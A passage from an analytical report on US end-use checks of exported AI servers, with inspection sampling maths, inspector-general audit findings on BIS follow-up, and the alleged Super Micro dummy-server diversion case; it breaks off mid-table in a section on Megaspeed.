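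BIS has often kept incomplete records of its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 Russia-related checks and found that specialists had left shipping records or evidence from the site out of the case system for 111 of them. The specialists later found more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the trip report. BIS guidelines required a trip summary in the system but did not explicitly require the photographs or other evidence behind it. If the serial numbers from a visit to an AI data centre were lost in this way, BIS could not use them later to trace a chip that turned up in China.

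### How many servers to examine

An officer does not have to examine every server to have a good chance of finding a problem. Suppose a site should have N servers, of which D are missing or false, and the officer examines n of them at random. If the test never misses a false server, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every server in the sample happens to be genuine. When the sample is a small part of the total, the formula is close to

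1 − (1 − D/N)^n

which is easier to work out on a calculator.

The table applies the exact formula to 2,107 servers, the number involved in one inspection in the prosecutions covered by EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

| Missing or false servers | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 (half) | 5 | 7 |
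| 211 (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 105 (5%) | 58 | 89 |
| 21 (1%) | 279 | 413 |
| 1 | 2,002 | 2,086 |

The simple formula gives 59 instead of 58 for the 5 percent case and 300 instead of 279 for the 1 percent case. It slightly overstates the number because it doesn't account for the officer never drawing the same server twice.

At five minutes per server, an officer could check the 58 servers needed to test for a 5 percent loss in just under five hours. Testing for a 1 percent loss means checking 279 servers, which would take about 23 hours, so the officer would need three long working days or the help of several colleagues. The size of the site has little effect on the sample needed. At a site with 10,000 servers, 5 percent of them false, the officer would need a sample of 59, only one more than at a site with 2,107.

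These figures hold only if the officer selects the sample at random and counts any server the operator cannot produce as a failure. An officer who examines the 58 servers nearest the door learns only about those servers. If the operator claims that six of the 58 are away for repair and the officer accepts this without evidence, the officer has counted six servers as present without seeing them.

### When a false server passes the test

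The formula so far assumes a perfect test. If a test catches a false server only some of the time, let s be the probability that it does so, known as its sensitivity. The approximate chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − sD/N)^n

The table uses the case in which 105 of the 2,107 servers are false.

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of finding a false server in a sample of 58 | Sample for a 95% chance |
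|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 95% | About 59 |
| 50% | 77% | About 119 |
| 10% | 25% | About 600 |
| 0% | 0% | None is large enough |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the sample the officer needs. If the sensitivity is zero, sD/N is zero whatever D and n are, so the officer finds nothing even after examining all 2,107 servers. If every server in a warehouse were a non-working replica with a convincing label, the officer could read labels for a week without discovering the fraud, but trying to switch on one server would expose it in minutes.

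The formula also overstates how well weak tests work. It treats each false server as an independent chance of detection, but someone who makes replicas will probably make them all the same way. If the labels fool the officer on the first server, they will probably fool the officer on the other 57 too. If there is a 50 percent chance that the officer can recognise this kind of replica at all, checking more servers cannot raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. An officer with a spare hour should therefore usually run a better test on a few servers rather than read more labels.

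### Spreading visits over many buyers

The same formula applies to buyers. Suppose 200 companies in a region have bought AI servers and ten of them have sent the hardware on to China. An officer who visits 51 of the companies at random has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten, if a visit to a diverter always exposes it. If a visit exposes a diverter only half the time, the officer needs just over 100 visits for the same chance.

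But finding one bad buyer is much less useful than finding one bad server, because a single replica is enough to put a whole site under suspicion, while catching one diverting company does little about the other nine. On average, 51 visits to randomly chosen buyers would reach only two or three of the ten. To catch most of them, the officer has to visit most of the buyers or choose much better than at random.

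The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. If 1 percent of those exports had been diverted and BIS had chosen which to check at random, the checks would almost certainly (99.8 percent) have included at least one diverted shipment, but they would have included only about six of the roughly 93,500 diverted.

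In a 2004 review of cruise missile and drone technology, GAO concluded that too few visits had taken place to determine the nature and extent of compliance. A few hundred visits would be enough to estimate the extent if BIS chose them at random, as pollsters choose respondents. BIS instead picks shipments that look risky, which is a better way to catch diverters but cannot show how common they are.

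An officer with limited time also has to choose between large samples at a few sites and small samples at many. Checking ten servers picked at random would almost certainly (99.9 percent) expose a buyer that had sold half its stock, but would expose one that had sold 5 percent only 40 percent of the time. Since selling everything is a bigger loss than selling a twentieth, I would favour small samples at many sites in most regions, with a strong test at each site. The exception is a site so large that 5 percent of its servers is a serious quantity, such as one with 2,107 servers, where 5 percent is 840 chips.

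### After the officer leaves

A visit shows only where the servers were that day. The operator can move them the next day, and passing a check may even lower the risk of being caught, because BIS has many other sites to visit. If BIS visited a random quarter of all sites each year, nearly a third would still go four years without a visit.

The officer's list of chip numbers is still of some use after the visit. If police or customs officers later find one of those chips in China, BIS will know that it left after the visit and can ask the operator what happened to it. A second visit at short notice would also help, if the host government allows one. Continuous methods such as cameras or location verification, which uses technical evidence from the chip, could cover the time between visits.

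Remote use is harder to detect because it requires no change in the building. The officer can see that a chip is busy, and an administrator can list the programs running on it, but neither shows who owns the company that rented it. The customer may be a reseller of computing power, and the real user may be one or two contracts away. Even complete customer records would cover only the arrangements up to the day of the visit.

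The think-tank paper *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) describes cloud access as the easiest way for restricted companies to get around controls on shipping chips. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for some of this access.

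## Ratings, watch lists and follow-up after a visit

A visit affects a company only if BIS records the result and acts on it. The export control officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. An export compliance specialist enters the findings in the case system, and the specialist's supervisor decides the final rating. The supervisor does not go on the visit and relies mainly on the trip summary, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

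### The three ratings

| Rating | Meaning | Specialist's deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user has the goods and complies with the licence and the rules | 10 days | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | 5 days | Watch List entry and an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 5 days | Watch List entry and, in some cases, nomination to the Unverified List |

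The deadlines come from a 2020 BIS guide. They run from the day the specialist receives the officer's results to the day the specialist submits them to the supervisor, who then closes the check. BIS told auditors that a company should be on the Watch List within days of closure.

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether someone broke the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. BIS guidelines require one for every unfavorable rating but not for an unverified one. Suppose an officer finds 60 of 100 AI servers. If the operator's records show that the other 40 went to Shenzhen, the rating is unfavorable and an inquiry must follow. If the manager says he doesn't know where they are, the rating may be only unverified, which gives an operator that has sold servers illegally some reason to keep quiet.

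BIS uses its internal Watch List to flag companies for extra screening when they appear in licence applications. The list did little to control AI servers in countries where most buyers needed no licence. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company could fail a check, go on the Watch List and order more servers the next week without BIS seeing an application. The seller would not have known about the failed check either, because the list is secret. Secrecy can help an investigation, since a public listing would warn the suspect.

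### What the Unverified List does to a company

The Unverified List is public and does not ban sales. Section 744.15 of the EAR, reproduced in eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, sets out its effects. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company. If the goods need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the company.

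In the statement, the company gives its physical address and names the end user, the end use and the destination country. It promises not to pass the goods to anyone the EAR prohibit from receiving them, and agrees to hand over its export records and cooperate with end-use checks on any transaction from the previous five years. One statement can cover repeat shipments of the same items between the same parties if the exporter keeps a log.

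That five-year promise is much longer than the 180 days China reportedly allows for checks on the mainland. But it binds only the company, so the Chinese Ministry of Commerce can still refuse the visit.

Exporters must also file an electronic record of every export to a listed company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Unverified List* page. A listed buyer is a "red flag", so the exporter must make further inquiries before selling. The law firm Steptoe describes the conditions as a "take-it-or-leave-it offer by BIS". Some suppliers probably decide the sale is not worth the trouble, and losing them may hurt a genuine company more than the paperwork does.

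For AI servers, the effect of a listing depends on whether the buyer needs a licence. Before the November 2026 rule, a listed Malaysian-owned company could sign the statement and keep buying without a licence. It now needs a licence for new servers, so the statement no longer applies to them, but the listing still gives BIS a reason to question or refuse the application.

#### Who is on the list

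An April 2025 copy of the Unverified List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744*, had about 170 entries. Roughly 100 were in mainland China and Hong Kong, many of them small electronics traders. Three were in Malaysia, one was in Singapore, and none were in Thailand or Indonesia. BIS added only one of these four South-East Asian companies after the AI chip controls began. A revision that took effect on 25 April 2025 added 18 companies, mostly in Finland, China and Türkiye, and none in South-East Asia, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports restricted to 18 entities added to unverified list*.

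This could mean that officers completed nearly all their checks in South-East Asia, that they made few checks there, or that specialists did not nominate the companies that officers failed to verify.

One Hong Kong entry shows how hard it is to keep such a list current. BIS listed Ling Ao Electronic Technology in January 2015 and had changed the entry four times by 2019. The entry now gives three company names and nine addresses. Three other companies on the list share an office in the Lee Garden One building. An exporter that searches the list only for a customer's name could miss a new company at a listed address.

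#### How a company gets off the list

BIS removes a company from the list after completing a check and confirming that the company is genuine. If the host government will not allow the visit, BIS can accept other evidence. The company can also ask for removal in writing. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides, and the company cannot appeal that decision within BIS.

In August 2023, BIS took 35 companies off the list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted on 35 entities* explains that BIS had verified 33 of them and moved the other two, both Russian, to the Entity List. Several entries in the 2025 copy of the list date from June 2014. Some of these companies have probably closed or changed their names, so nobody has much reason to ask for their removal.

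Few companies seem to request removal from the Unverified List or the Entity List, or changes to their listings. BIS expects 20 such requests in total across the two lists and estimates that each takes 15 hours to prepare, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

### How the Entity List differs

| | Watch List | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
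| Public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual ground | An unfavorable or unverified check | A check that BIS could not complete | Involvement, or a risk of it, in activities contrary to US interests |
| Who decides | BIS | BIS | A committee of several departments |
| Main effect | Extra screening of licence applications | No licence exceptions, and a signed statement for licence-free goods | A licence requirement, often with a presumption of denial |

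The Entity List is the strongest of the three. Any department on the committee can propose a company, and the members must vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President. The committee can also notify a party individually by letter instead of publishing an entry.

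BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a failed check. On 23 November 2026, it filed a rule adding the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips but does not say that any diversion took place. Supplying any of the seven with an item subject to the EAR now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The listing restricts their future purchases but does not restore BIS's control over any chips they already have.

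A criminal inquiry can delay action by BIS. Less than two weeks before the listing, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry into Megaspeed. The Justice Department, which was investigating the company, had asked for the case.

The list is also only useful if BIS keeps adding to it, because smuggling networks can replace a listed company with a new one. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. They link the halt to the trade truce with China. In that period, even a specialist who followed up correctly on an unfavorable check could not have counted on BIS to impose the strongest penalty, addition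 to the Entity List.

Subsidiaries are another gap because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended the rule covering companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues this suspension until 10 January 2027, which may be one reason the November rule names several Megaspeed companies separately.

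### Checks in China that stayed open

Two 2026 audits by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General tested whether BIS staff followed these procedures. The China audit covered all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from October 2019 to September 2024. The auditors compared the case records with the deadlines and the required follow-up, and interviewed a specialist and supervisors about the checks that had stayed open.

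They found 99 open checks, about 15 percent of the total, including the 23 that never took place. Of the other 76, half had been open for less than a year, 30 for one to two years, and eight for longer, including two for more than four years. Officers had made most of the 76 visits, but the specialist had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Leaving a favorable result in the system for a year does little harm, but if the result is unfavorable, BIS may keep licensing goods to a company its own officer has reported.

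Because of these delays, specialists had not opened required leads for five checks or added Chinese companies to the Watch List after 13 checks. The public report does not give the number of unfavorable or unverified results among the 642 checks, so the checks without follow-up could be a small share of such results or most of them.

One BIS supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot send reminders. Supervisors have to open each record to see whether a check is overdue. BIS said it had no plans to add reminders because it intended to overhaul its systems, including this one. With 174 verifications selected in fiscal 2024, a shared spreadsheet of due dates would have been enough in the meantime.

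BIS also could not use the 23 missed visits as grounds for putting those companies on the Unverified List. It can list a company only if the check failed for reasons outside the US government's control, and an officer's failure to visit is not such a reason. After the auditors pointed out the omissions, BIS entered internal notices so that the companies would face more scrutiny before receiving further US exports. In the 13 cases, it also added companies to the Watch List, opened leads, or did both.

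The inspector general had already reported in 2020 that some end-use checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating.

### Late and missing follow-up on Russia

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined follow-up more closely in its audit of checks relating to Russia and Belarus. Of the 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, supervisors rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed every unfavorable and unverified check, along with 25 favorable ones they selected by judgement.

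Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. BIS officials agreed that specialists should have opened leads for them, and blamed a lack of oversight or said that staff had taken other action. Follow-up on the 94 unverified checks was much worse. The table shows how long after BIS closed the check the company went on the Watch List.

| Watch List entry | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
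|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After more than a year | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Never made | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| All unverified checks | 29 | 65 | 94 |

Specialists made 26 of the 94 entries on time. For fiscal 2022, 25 of the 29 entries took more than a year or were never made. The record improved in fiscal 2023, even though BIS was making nearly three times as many Russia-related checks. Two-thirds of that year's entries were still late or missing. The longest delay was 706 days. Specialists made 19 of the late entries only after the auditors asked about them, so without the audit as many as 34 of the 94 might still have been missing.

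BIS attributed the delays to its workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia. That plausibly explains some of them, but adding a name to an internal list should take only minutes.

Specialists also made little use of the Unverified List. None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. BIS guidelines leave nomination to the specialist's judgement, so some omissions may have been reasonable. But in 19 cases, specialists told the auditors they should have nominated the company. One of these companies was the supposed recipient in Hong Kong that had no premises there. The officer had recommended listing it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover for the failure to do so.

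The auditors had also planned to assess whether BIS punished violators properly, but too few cases had closed. BIS had opened 290 cases relating to exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. Such cases generally take four to five years. At that pace, an AI chip case opened in October 2022, when the controls began, would close between late 2026 and late 2027.

Neither audit reports AI chips separately, so the number of late or missing entries that involved AI servers is unknown, but the same follow-up requirements apply to AI servers. A data-centre operator could place several large orders during a 706-day delay.

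### How BIS replied

BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit, under which supervisors are to track each verification from approval to closure and report any unfinished follow-up. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS also agreed to require supervisors to confirm the follow-up before closing a check.

BIS disputed the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce export controls on China, because the auditors had examined only end-use checks. The objection to the wording is fair, since BIS also investigates, licenses and prosecutes, but it does not change the count of overdue checks. The inspector general answered that end-use checks are still the main way BIS confirms that exported goods have not been diverted.

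BIS had to give the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General action plans by 3 July and 22 August 2026. The office's web page for the China audit showed no plan in August, though BIS may have submitted one without publishing it. Until a plan or a later audit appears, the only evidence of improvement is promises. The office has said it may report separately on how BIS selects and completes checks on goods restricted for China.

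### Does a 20 percent failure rate show that checks work?

BIS defends its Russia-related checks mainly on the grounds that almost 20 percent ended without a favorable rating. That figure includes 94 incomplete checks as well as the 38 that indicated a violation. Among the 582 completed checks, officers found signs of a violation in 38, or 6.5 percent.

Counting incomplete checks as successes means the rate can rise even as BIS knows less about where goods are. If host governments had blocked another 100 visits that would otherwise have ended favorably, the rate would have risen from 20 to 34 percent. BIS could make a stronger case by separating companies that officers could not find from visits that governments blocked. The audit does not include this breakdown.

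The share of checks with unfavorable results rose from about 1 percent in fiscal 2022 (2 of 174) to about 7 percent in fiscal 2023 (36 of 502). This is better evidence for BIS than the 20 percent figure. Specialists may have become better at choosing targets, but diversion may also have become more common as the sanctions tightened, which would have raised the rate even without better targeting.

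A random sample would help tell these apart. If 5 percent of randomly chosen checks also indicated a violation, the specialists' searches would add almost nothing. If the random rate were 0.5 percent, the specialists would be finding violations about 11 times as often as random selection does. Two hundred random checks, about 13 percent of a year's total, would allow a rough comparison.

Even a high detection rate would not prove that the checks reduce diversion, because BIS also has to act on what officers find. In more than a third of the unverified cases, it had not made the Watch List entry when the auditors asked. The rate also depends on the favorable ratings being correct. The auditors reviewed the paperwork for 25 of the 544 favorable checks and did not revisit the sites. If an operator deceives an officer with fake servers, the check counts as favorable, lowers the 20 percent figure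 and triggers no follow-up.

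## The Super Micro case: dummy servers shown to inspectors

The best-documented attempt to deceive an officer checking AI servers took place in a South-East Asian warehouse in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers, made by the Californian company Super Micro (often written Supermicro), were already in China, and that two men prepared for the inspection by putting serial-number stickers on non-working replicas.

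The indictment, unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on 19 March 2026, charges three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Most of the details below are allegations that have not been tested at trial.

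### How the servers allegedly reached China

Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allegedly told executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

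Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. If it had no Chinese parent, these purchases probably needed no licence at the time, so Super Micro's compliance staff were the main people who could question an order before it shipped.

Company-1's orders grew fast. In the fourth quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million and was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer, according to the indictment as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of servers went through Company-1 to China. That is about $170 million a week, compared with less than $8 million a week in the earlier quarter. Although large orders arrive in bursts, a customer growing this fast should have had to show where it was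 putting the servers.

Prosecutors have not published the number of servers diverted. The Justice Department's release quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds", while *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities". At $280,000 to $500,000 each, $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,800 servers, so "hundreds" is probably too low.

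### How the orders got past Super Micro's own checks

Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growth, put holds on shipments to Company-1 and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. When the team asked about Company-1's business, the defendants drafted false answers on encrypted messaging apps and pressed some compliance staff to release the servers.

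Liaw's position would have made that pressure hard to resist, because a compliance employee who stopped a shipment to Company-1 was holding up a sale that a founder and director wanted. Liaw had given up all his posts in 2018 after an internal investigation linked to the company's accounting, but he returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*.

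The defendants also allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. At the same range of prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 5,000 to 9,000 servers, which would need roughly 50 to 90 megawatts before cooling. Few companies in the region have that much capacity, and a landlord or electricity supplier could have confirmed by phone whether Company-1 did.

The company's audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the auditors were looking at dummies, and that the defendants had staged thousands of them where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. The group organised an on-site team to set up the dummies and arranged its meals, according to Fortune (2026). Chang also allegedly managed the auditors' access and found a "friendly" auditor. EconoTimes reports that one auditor was away from the site and staying with a buyer, so it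 is unclear who counted the servers.

Even an honest count of 2,107 would have covered only between a quarter and two-fifths of the servers that $2.5 billion would buy. The audit may have covered only some deliveries, or Company-1 may have claimed that the other servers were elsewhere. An auditor should have compared the count with everything Company-1 had bought and asked to see the rest.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

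The Commerce Department carried out its post-shipment verification in December 2025, about four months after the company's audit and seven months after the spring shipments. Prosecutors say the servers it was meant to check had by then left for China.

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse. They unpacked dummy servers, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back into Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. The indictment accuses him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

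#### What the officer concluded

Neither prosecutors nor BIS has published the officer's findings or the rating of the check. The Justice Department says the men staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, and Gerut describes the dummies as serving "to fool" the Commerce Department. Both phrases describe the purpose of the deception without establishing whether it worked. The charges don't establish that either, because conspiring to defraud the government is a crime even if the fraud fails.

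The officer may have accepted the replicas as real servers, become suspicious, or known before arriving that the real ones were gone. In the last case, the visit could have been a way to find out what Company-1 would do when asked to show its servers.

#### When investigators knew

The timing suggests that an investigation was already under way when the inspection took place. Export cases usually take years, but prosecutors filed this indictment on 17 March 2026, only about three months after the inspection, and it covers two years of orders, payments and private messages. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the day the court unsealed the charges, says the company "has been cooperating fully with the government's investigation". The company must therefore have known about the investigation before that day, although the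 statement gives no starting date.

None of this proves that investigators knew about the replicas before the officer saw them. They may have been looking into Company-1's orders for months and found the camera footage only afterwards.

#### What exposed the scheme

The footage and the encrypted messages are the most important evidence prosecutors have described publicly. Prosecutors have not explained how they obtained either, or what first made them suspicious. It could have been the inspection, a tip, bank records, or the compliance team's questions. Payments for the servers went through banks in New York, so investigators could have traced the money without visiting any warehouse.

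The case is therefore weak evidence about whether end-use checks catch diverters. BIS did choose a buyer that was clearly worth visiting, Company-1. But the visit came too late to stop the shipments, and it is unknown whether the check contributed to the arrests.

### Which tests would have caught the fraud

The table lists the safeguards that the defendants allegedly tried to defeat. The last column is this report's judgement of what would probably have exposed them. Prosecutors have not published such a list.

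| Safeguard | How the defendants allegedly got around it | Test that would probably have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Declared end user | Company-1 ordered in its own name, with false records to match | Ask for its accounts and customer contracts, to see who was paying for $2.5 billion of servers |
| Shipment holds | False answers and pressure on compliance staff | Let only someone independent of sales lift a hold |
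| Leases | False agreements for data-centre space | Call the landlord and the electricity supplier, then visit the site |
| Independent auditor | Chang arranged a "friendly" one | Send an auditor whom the sales staff did not choose and Company-1 does not host |
| Count of servers | Replicas made up the number | Switch on a few servers chosen on the spot |
| Labels and serial numbers | Stickers moved onto the replicas | Read the identifiers from the chips themselves |
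| Interview on site | Sun posed as a law firm's assistant | Ask everyone for identification and call the firm |

Even a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer would probably not have helped the officer detect the dummy servers. If Sun and the broker had the right labels, every number on the list would have matched a box in the warehouse.

Moving stickers from real servers to replicas is also cheap. If each replica cost $2,000, 2,107 of them would cost about $4.2 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $590 million price of the real servers. Inspectors would have exposed the replicas by trying to switch on a single one.

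The defendants allegedly used some of the same dummies in both August and December, which created another opportunity to detect them. If the company's auditors had put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each server they counted, the officer could have looked for those seals four months later. Broken seals, or sealed machines with new serial numbers, would have needed an explanation. Comparing photographs from the two inspections might also have worked, if Super Micro had shared its own with BIS. The fresh stickers suggest that the officer was checking different serial numbers from those the auditors had seen. If so, the photographs could have shown the same scratched case under two numbers.

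The officer could also have asked for the warehouse's security recordings. If the cameras that filmed Sun belonged to the warehouse, the most damaging evidence in the case was in the building during the inspection. Company-1 could have refused, but a refusal would have been useful information.

BIS should probably have spoken to Super Micro's compliance team before the visit, and may have done so. The officer would have learned much more from the team's holds and audits than from an invoice. But two of the alleged conspirators also worked at Super Micro, so the officer would have needed a contact in compliance who could keep the request confidential.

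Most of these tests would have come after the servers were gone. The power and lease checks were the best chance of preventing the diversion, because the compliance team could have done them while it was holding shipments. At $280,000 each, Company-1's purchases in the 2024 quarter already came to about 350 servers, which would need around 3.5 megawatts. If nobody could find a working site of that size, Super Micro had reason to refuse the much larger orders of 2025.

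### What Sun has admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. According to AsiaOne, these included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three.

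EconoTimes dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, but there was most likely only one plea. Its report gives the same four counts and the same sentencing date, 8 September 2027, and court papers public by 9 October had already recorded his plea, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*. The later date may refer to a new filing of the agreement, or it may be a mistake.

By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that he took part in the conspiracies. The evidence for a scheme to send servers to China is therefore much stronger than it was in March. His plea does not admit every allegation in the indictment, and press accounts still attribute the hair dryer and the false statements to prosecutors. It also proves nothing against Liaw or Chang, who can contest the same facts. The plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home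 detention in New York.

Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes reported in December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027, probably for the trial after another delay. If the Commerce officer testifies, the public may learn what the officer thought of the servers in the warehouse.

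Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so if he stays there, he may never face the charges in New York.

### Super Micro's position

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued in a letter to stakeholders that the people charged had deceived the company too. The indictment partly supports this claim, since it presents the compliance team as the target of the false documents and the staged audit. But Liaw, who is accused of the deception, was a director and senior executive of the company.

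In August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that its independent directors had finished an internal investigation. Dow Jones' *Super Micro Completes Probe, Clears Senior Management in Alleged Smuggling Scheme* reports that they found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. This finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. Circuit Magazine reports that the company dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development after the investigation. The dismissals suggest that the problems went beyond the two employees in the indictment, but they do not show that the dismissed employees knew about the alleged smuggling.

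The investigation involved outside lawyers and forensic accountants, which gives it some weight, but it is still the company's report on itself, and the company had a strong interest in the result. The grand jury subpoena shows that prosecutors wanted evidence from Super Micro, but companies often receive subpoenas as witnesses.

Nvidia, which made the chips, responded to the indictment by calling the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" and said it gives no service or support to diverted systems. The lack of support may make smuggled servers less attractive, but if the allegations are true, customers still bought at least $510 million worth of them in a few weeks.

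### The Taiwanese indictment

In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. EconoTimes reports this alongside the Super Micro charges but does not name the nine or link the servers to Company-1. The American indictment refers to the H100, H200 and B200, so the 130 B300 servers were probably separate shipments.

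Taiwanese prosecutors can search premises and question witnesses in Taiwan, where American officers need permission to do so. This is a considerable advantage in investigating servers that Super Micro ships through Taiwan.

The figures also suggest that a simple inspection could have worked if all 130 servers were supposed to be at one site. An officer who asked to see five at random would have had almost a 99 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 74 missing servers.

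## Other diversion cases and how they came to light

As far as the public can tell, visits by US officers have played a small part in uncovering the known cases of AI chip diversion. Tips, trade records, seized shipments and journalists have mattered more. In the largest case, Megaspeed, both Nvidia and US agents made visits, but outsiders still can't say where all the chips are.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-registered company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in South-East Asian data centres and rents out their computing power. It used to be called 7Road International and began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Within three years of its launch in 2023, it had become Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. It rented chips at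 many sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence and whether it is, in practice, a Chinese company. If it is, its purchases since November 2023 needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If neither is true, renting the chips to Alibaba was generally legal until the November 2026 rule.

Some evidence suggests that Megaspeed is controlled from China, but it is not conclusive. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Alibaba's loan alone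 would not establish who controls Megaspeed, because a secured loan does not make the lender a parent company.

#### What Megaspeed bought

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg examined, as reported in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the hardware was Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Buying early to avoid a licence requirement was legal if Megaspeed was not a Chinese company.

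US officials noticed that the imports exceeded the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. An analyst could have compared that figure with the disclosed capacity without visiting the sites.

#### What Nvidia found

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites in 2025 and gave the results to US officials. The company's public statements became more cautious and then more confident.

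| Date | What Nvidia or its records said | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
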